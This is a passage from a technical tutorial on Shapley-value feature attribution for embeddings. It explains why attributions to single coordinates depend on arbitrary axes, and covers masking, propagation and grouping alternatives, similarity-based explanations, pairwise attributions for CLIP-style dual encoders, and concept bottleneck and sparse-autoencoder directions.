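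The gap depends on which features a joint effect involves. Suppose it involves *a* coordinates of the embedding and *b* other features. An equal split gives the coordinates a total of *a*/(*a* + *b*), whereas the embedding as a single feature would get 1/(1 + *b*). These are equal only if *a* = 1 or *b* = 0, so the sum matches the single-feature value when no joint effect involves both several coordinates and other features. Otherwise, longer vectors get more credit, just as a scan does when we cut it into more patches. The distortion should be smaller when we compare two words in a sentence, because their vectors have the same length.

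With DeepSHAP, the coordinates' total credit also depends on the order in which the network multiplies the factors, because the last factor gets half the credit. If z is last, the coordinates get 1/2 in total, which happens to equal the single-feature value. If e₁ is last, they get 3/4.

Someone who asks how much a word mattered probably means the whole word, and a word is either in a sentence or not. The single-feature value is therefore the better target, and KernelSHAP can estimate it directly by treating each token as a feature. Summing DeepSHAP's values over a token's embedding dimensions can still be a useful fast approximation if the sums agree with the single-feature values on a few short texts.

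### Rotating an embedding

Suppose a hospital stores a 512-number vector for each scan, made by an encoder that another company trained. A risk model takes this vector and 20 blood measurements as input, which gives a table with 532 columns. The 512 columns from the encoder differ from the other 20 because the axes they represent may be arbitrary.

A small model shows why. Suppose the embedding is e = (1, 1) and the model sums its coordinates, each with a weight of 1, to get 2. With a baseline of zeros, each coordinate gets an attribution of 1. If we rotate both the embedding and the weights clockwise by 45 degrees, the model still computes the same function of the scan, but the first coordinate gets all the credit. Other changes of axes can produce stranger attributions, as in the last row of the table, where the first coordinate becomes e₁ + 9e₂ and the weights change to compensate.

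| Version of the model | Embedding | Weights | Output | Attributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 and 1 |
| Rotated | (√2, 0) | (√2, 0) | 2 | 2 and 0 |
| Slanted axes | (10, 1) | (1, −8) | 2 | 10 and −8 |

All of these are exact Shapley values, so more computation wouldn't show which is right. They depend on the chosen axes as much as on the scan. Training may not determine the axes either, because the usual penalty on large weights depends only on the sum of their squares, which a rotation leaves unchanged. Two training runs could therefore produce equally good embeddings with unrelated coordinates.

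Adding up the coordinates removes the problem here, since every row sums to 2, but it doesn't always. If we rotate the embedding in f = e₁ × e₂ × z by 45 degrees, the new coordinates are u = (e₁ + e₂)/√2 and w = (e₂ − e₁)/√2, and the same function becomes

$$f=\tfrac12\,(u^2-w^2)\,z.$$

For the explicand, u = √2 and w = 0. Since w equals its baseline, its attribution is 0, and u and z get 1/2 each. The rotation has changed the embedding's total from 2/3 to 1/2. Treated as a single feature, the embedding gets 1/2 both before and after the rotation, because switching the whole vector at once doesn't depend on the choice of axes.

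A network's axes are not always entirely arbitrary. A linear layer placed directly after the embedding can absorb any rotation, but a ReLU placed there acts on each coordinate separately, so the next layer's weights can't undo the rotation. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah also found in 2023 that some coordinates inside transformers take unusually large values, and traced this to Adam, a common training algorithm that adjusts each coordinate on its own scale. Neither effect gives the axes a meaning that a reader could use.

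### Half-replaced vectors

Attributions for single coordinates also depend on hybrid vectors, which take some coordinates from the explicand and the rest from the baseline. Many encoders scale every vector to length 1. If the explicand's vector is (1, 0) and the baseline's is (0, 1), mixing them produces (1, 1), with length 1.41, and (0, 0), with length 0. Such an encoder can't produce either vector from any scan, so the risk model never received anything like them in training.

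Token vectors have the same problem. Mixing the coordinates of two 768-number vectors that differ in every coordinate can produce 2⁷⁶⁸ − 2 hybrids, but a vocabulary might have only 50,000 tokens, so almost none of the hybrids can represent a real token. Sarpong and Commey list such inputs, which they call off-manifold, among the common reasons attribution methods fail.

Even before any mixing, a baseline can fail to represent a real input. Sarpong and Commey note that many gradient implementations use an all-zeros vector, but this may not match any token in the embedding table or any image. A better choice is the vector of a real item, such as a randomly chosen scan or the padding token that the model saw in training. If SHAP then replaces the whole vector at once, the risk model receives only vectors that belong to real inputs, though they may still be implausible matches for the blood measurements.

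### Explaining the original words or pixels

There are three practical ways to avoid attributions for single coordinates. They differ mainly in how much access they need to the encoder and the original data.

| Method | Access needed | Computation per explanation | What gets the credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask the original input and rerun the encoder | Original inputs, and the ability to run the encoder | One encoder pass per masked version | Words or image patches |
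| Propagate through the encoder | Original inputs, the encoder's weights and an unbroken gradient path | A forward and backward pass through both models per background row | Tokens or pixels |
| Group the coordinates | Stored vectors only | Passes through the prediction model only | The whole input |

*Masking* gives the most useful answer and needs the least access to the encoder. It can estimate exact Shapley values for words or patches, even when the encoder runs on another company's server. But with 2,048 coalitions and 100 background scans, it would take 204,800 encoder passes per patient. At 500 images a second, that is about seven minutes, and it could be expensive if the company charges for each call.

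Storing the encoder's outputs can greatly reduce this computation when the model has other inputs. Suppose we divide the scan into four blocks and keep the 20 blood measurements as separate features. The 2,048 coalitions contain at most 16 different combinations of blocks, so with 100 background scans the encoder runs at most 1,600 times, which takes about three seconds. The risk model still runs 204,800 times, but it is probably much smaller than the encoder. Models that use the same embedding can also share the stored vectors.

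*Propagation* is usually faster. It treats the encoder and the risk model as one pipeline and applies DeepSHAP, or G-DeepSHAP if the risk model consists of trees. The final attributions are for the pixels, so the embedding is only an intermediate step.

The choice of axes for the embedding then often stops affecting the attributions. Suppose two pixels, each with value 1, pass unchanged into the coordinates e₁ and e₂ of the small model above. In the rotated version, each pixel contributes 1/√2 of its value to the first coordinate, whose weight is √2. These multiply to 1, so each pixel gets an attribution of 1 in both versions, even though the coordinates' attributions changed from 1 and 1 to 2 and 0. The rotation cancels exactly if the layers on either side of the embedding are linear. However, the Rescale rule now introduces errors in the encoder too, which may have far more layers than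 the risk model.

*Grouping* is the only one of these methods available to someone who has the vectors but not the scans. It reduces the 532 columns to 21 features, and the result doesn't depend on the axes. One value for the whole scan may be enough for many audits. If it isn't, the analyst has to ask for the scans, because no calculation on the stored vectors can recover which part of a scan mattered.

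### When the embedding is the output

Some models output a vector rather than a prediction. A search engine's encoder, for example, turns each picture into a vector with 512 coordinates. Shapley values divide up a single number, and Sarpong and Commey define attribution only for models with a single output, or for one class's score at a time. We could explain each coordinate separately, but that would produce 512 sets of attributions, and the vector's axes may be arbitrary.

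It makes more sense to choose a single number that describes what the embedding is for. Usually this is its similarity to a reference vector r, such as the dot product r · e(x). If the reference comes from the same encoder, rotating the embedding space rotates both vectors and leaves the dot product unchanged. Because Shapley values are additive, the attribution of a patch i is

$$\phi_i(r\cdot e)=\sum_k r_k\,\phi_i(e_k).$$

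DeepSHAP can compute this in one backward pass per background row instead of 512. With KernelSHAP, the encoder outputs a complete vector for each masked picture, so one can store those vectors and explain the similarity to any number of references without running the encoder again.

The choice of similarity measure can matter too. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus showed in 2024 that some linear recommender models don't fix the scale of each embedding coordinate. Rescaling the coordinates doesn't change the recommendations, but it can change the *cosine similarity* of two films, which is the dot product of their vectors after both are scaled to length 1. The safest score to explain is the one the system uses to make decisions.

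In 2022, Crabbé and van der Schaar proposed using the embedding of the picture being explained as the reference. A patch then gets a high attribution if hiding it moves the picture's embedding away from its original position. This method needs no labels or second picture, but its attributions mix what is distinctive about the picture with what it shares with all the others.

Lin, Chen and colleagues dealt with this in 2023 by comparing the explicand with two sets of examples, a corpus C and a foil F:

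$$s(x)=\frac1{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\operatorname{sim}(x,c)-\frac1{|F|}\sum_{f\in F}\operatorname{sim}(x,f).$$

Here sim is the similarity of two embeddings. Suppose the explicand is a dog on grass, the corpus contains dogs, and the foil contains random outdoor photographs. If a patch of grass adds 0.2 to the average similarity with each set, its attribution is 0.2 when we explain similarity to the corpus alone, but 0 when we subtract similarity to the foil. The attributions then reflect what makes the picture resemble dogs in particular. They also depend on the choice of foil, so a report of them should describe both sets.

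### Matching words to image regions

*Dual encoders* such as OpenAI's CLIP have one encoder for images and another for text. Training pulls the vectors of matching images and captions together, and the model scores a pair by how similar their vectors are. If we hold the caption fixed, the score is a function of the image alone, so any of the methods above can find the patches that affect it. They don't show which word each patch matched.

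Suppose that a picture shows a dog and a ball and the caption contains both words. A model that matches them correctly might compute

$$s=\text{dog}_{\text{image}}\times\text{dog}_{\text{text}}+\text{ball}_{\text{image}}\times\text{ball}_{\text{text}},$$

where every term is 0 in the baseline and 1 in the explicand. The score is 2, and each of the four features gets 0.5. A faulty model that matched the dog in the picture with the word "ball", and the ball with the word "dog", would give exactly the same attributions. To tell these models apart, we need attributions for pairs of features. The correct model gives 1 to each matching pair, and the faulty one gives 1 to each mismatched pair.

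Möller, Nikolaev and Padó introduced a method of this kind in 2023 for encoders that compare two texts. It extends Integrated Gradients to pairs. If e and g are the two encoders, x and t their inputs, and x′ and t′ the baselines, then

$$\big(e(x)-e(x')\big)^{\top}\big(g(t)-g(t')\big)=\sum_{i,j}(x_i-x'_i)\,\big[\bar J_e^{\top}\bar J_g\big]_{ij}\,(t_j-t'_j).$$

J̄ₑ and J̄g contain the derivatives of every output coordinate, averaged along a straight line from the baseline to the input. Each term in the sum is the attribution of one pair. For text, the tⱼ are coordinates of the token embeddings, so the user adds up the attributions of each token's coordinates. Averaging all the derivatives is much slower than DeepSHAP, because it generally takes one backward pass per output coordinate at each point on the line.

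Möller, Tilli and colleagues applied this approach to CLIP models in 2025. They found that the models match parts of captions with the right regions of images, but that this ability varies widely between types of object and changes on images unlike the training data. A single accuracy score would not reveal these differences.

In 2025, Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues introduced *FIxLIP*, a black-box method that hides patches and words, records the similarity scores, and fits a model with one term per feature and one per pair. The weights come from Banzhaf values, which are related to Shapley values but don't require the attributions to sum to the score. On two standard image datasets, the pairwise explanations did better than attributions for single features. Losing the exact sum is a problem for anyone who wants to divide up the score, but it matters less for finding which word matched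 which region.

This kind of sampling also takes less computation with dual encoders. The two encoders don't interact until the final dot product, so 100 masked pictures and 100 masked captions need only 200 encoder passes to produce 10,000 scores. A network that combines the picture and the text in its early layers would need 10,000 passes for the same scores.

### Coordinates with tested meanings

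Attributions for single coordinates are useful when someone has given the coordinates meanings and checked them. In 2020, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues did this with *concept bottleneck models*. They trained a network to predict labelled concepts, such as the presence of bone spurs, from a knee X-ray, and then to predict the severity of arthritis from those concepts alone. The axes of the concept vector are not arbitrary, because rotating it would destroy the match between coordinates and labels. Replacing one coordinate also makes sense, because a patient could have the same knee without bone spurs. When the researchers replaced wrong concept values with correct ones, the arthritis predictions improved, which is good evidence that the network used the coordinates as intended.

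Mahinpei and colleagues showed in 2021 that concept scores can carry information that helps the final prediction but is unrelated to the named concept. A high attribution for "bone spurs" could therefore partly reflect something else in the X-ray. Before relying on that attribution, one should check on new images that the coordinate labeled "bone spurs" responds only to bone spurs, and that altering its value changes the prediction in the expected way.

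For an embedding that already exists, researchers can look for meaningful directions afterwards. A *sparse autoencoder* learns a large collection of directions dₖ and rewrites each embedding as a combination of a few of them:

$$e=c+\sum_k a_k d_k+\text{error},$$

where c is a constant vector and most of the strengths aₖ are zero. Pach, Karthik and colleagues reported in 2025 that the units of such autoencoders, trained on CLIP's embeddings, responded to more consistent sets of images than CLIP's own coordinates did.

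If the next step multiplies the embedding by weights w, the attribution of direction k against a baseline of zero strength is aₖ(w · dₖ). Rotating the embedding, the directions and the weights together leaves this unchanged, unlike the attributions in the rotation example. The error term must also count as a feature, or the attributions won't sum to the change in the output. If the error term gets a large share of the attribution, the named directions explain little of the prediction, however clear their meanings are.
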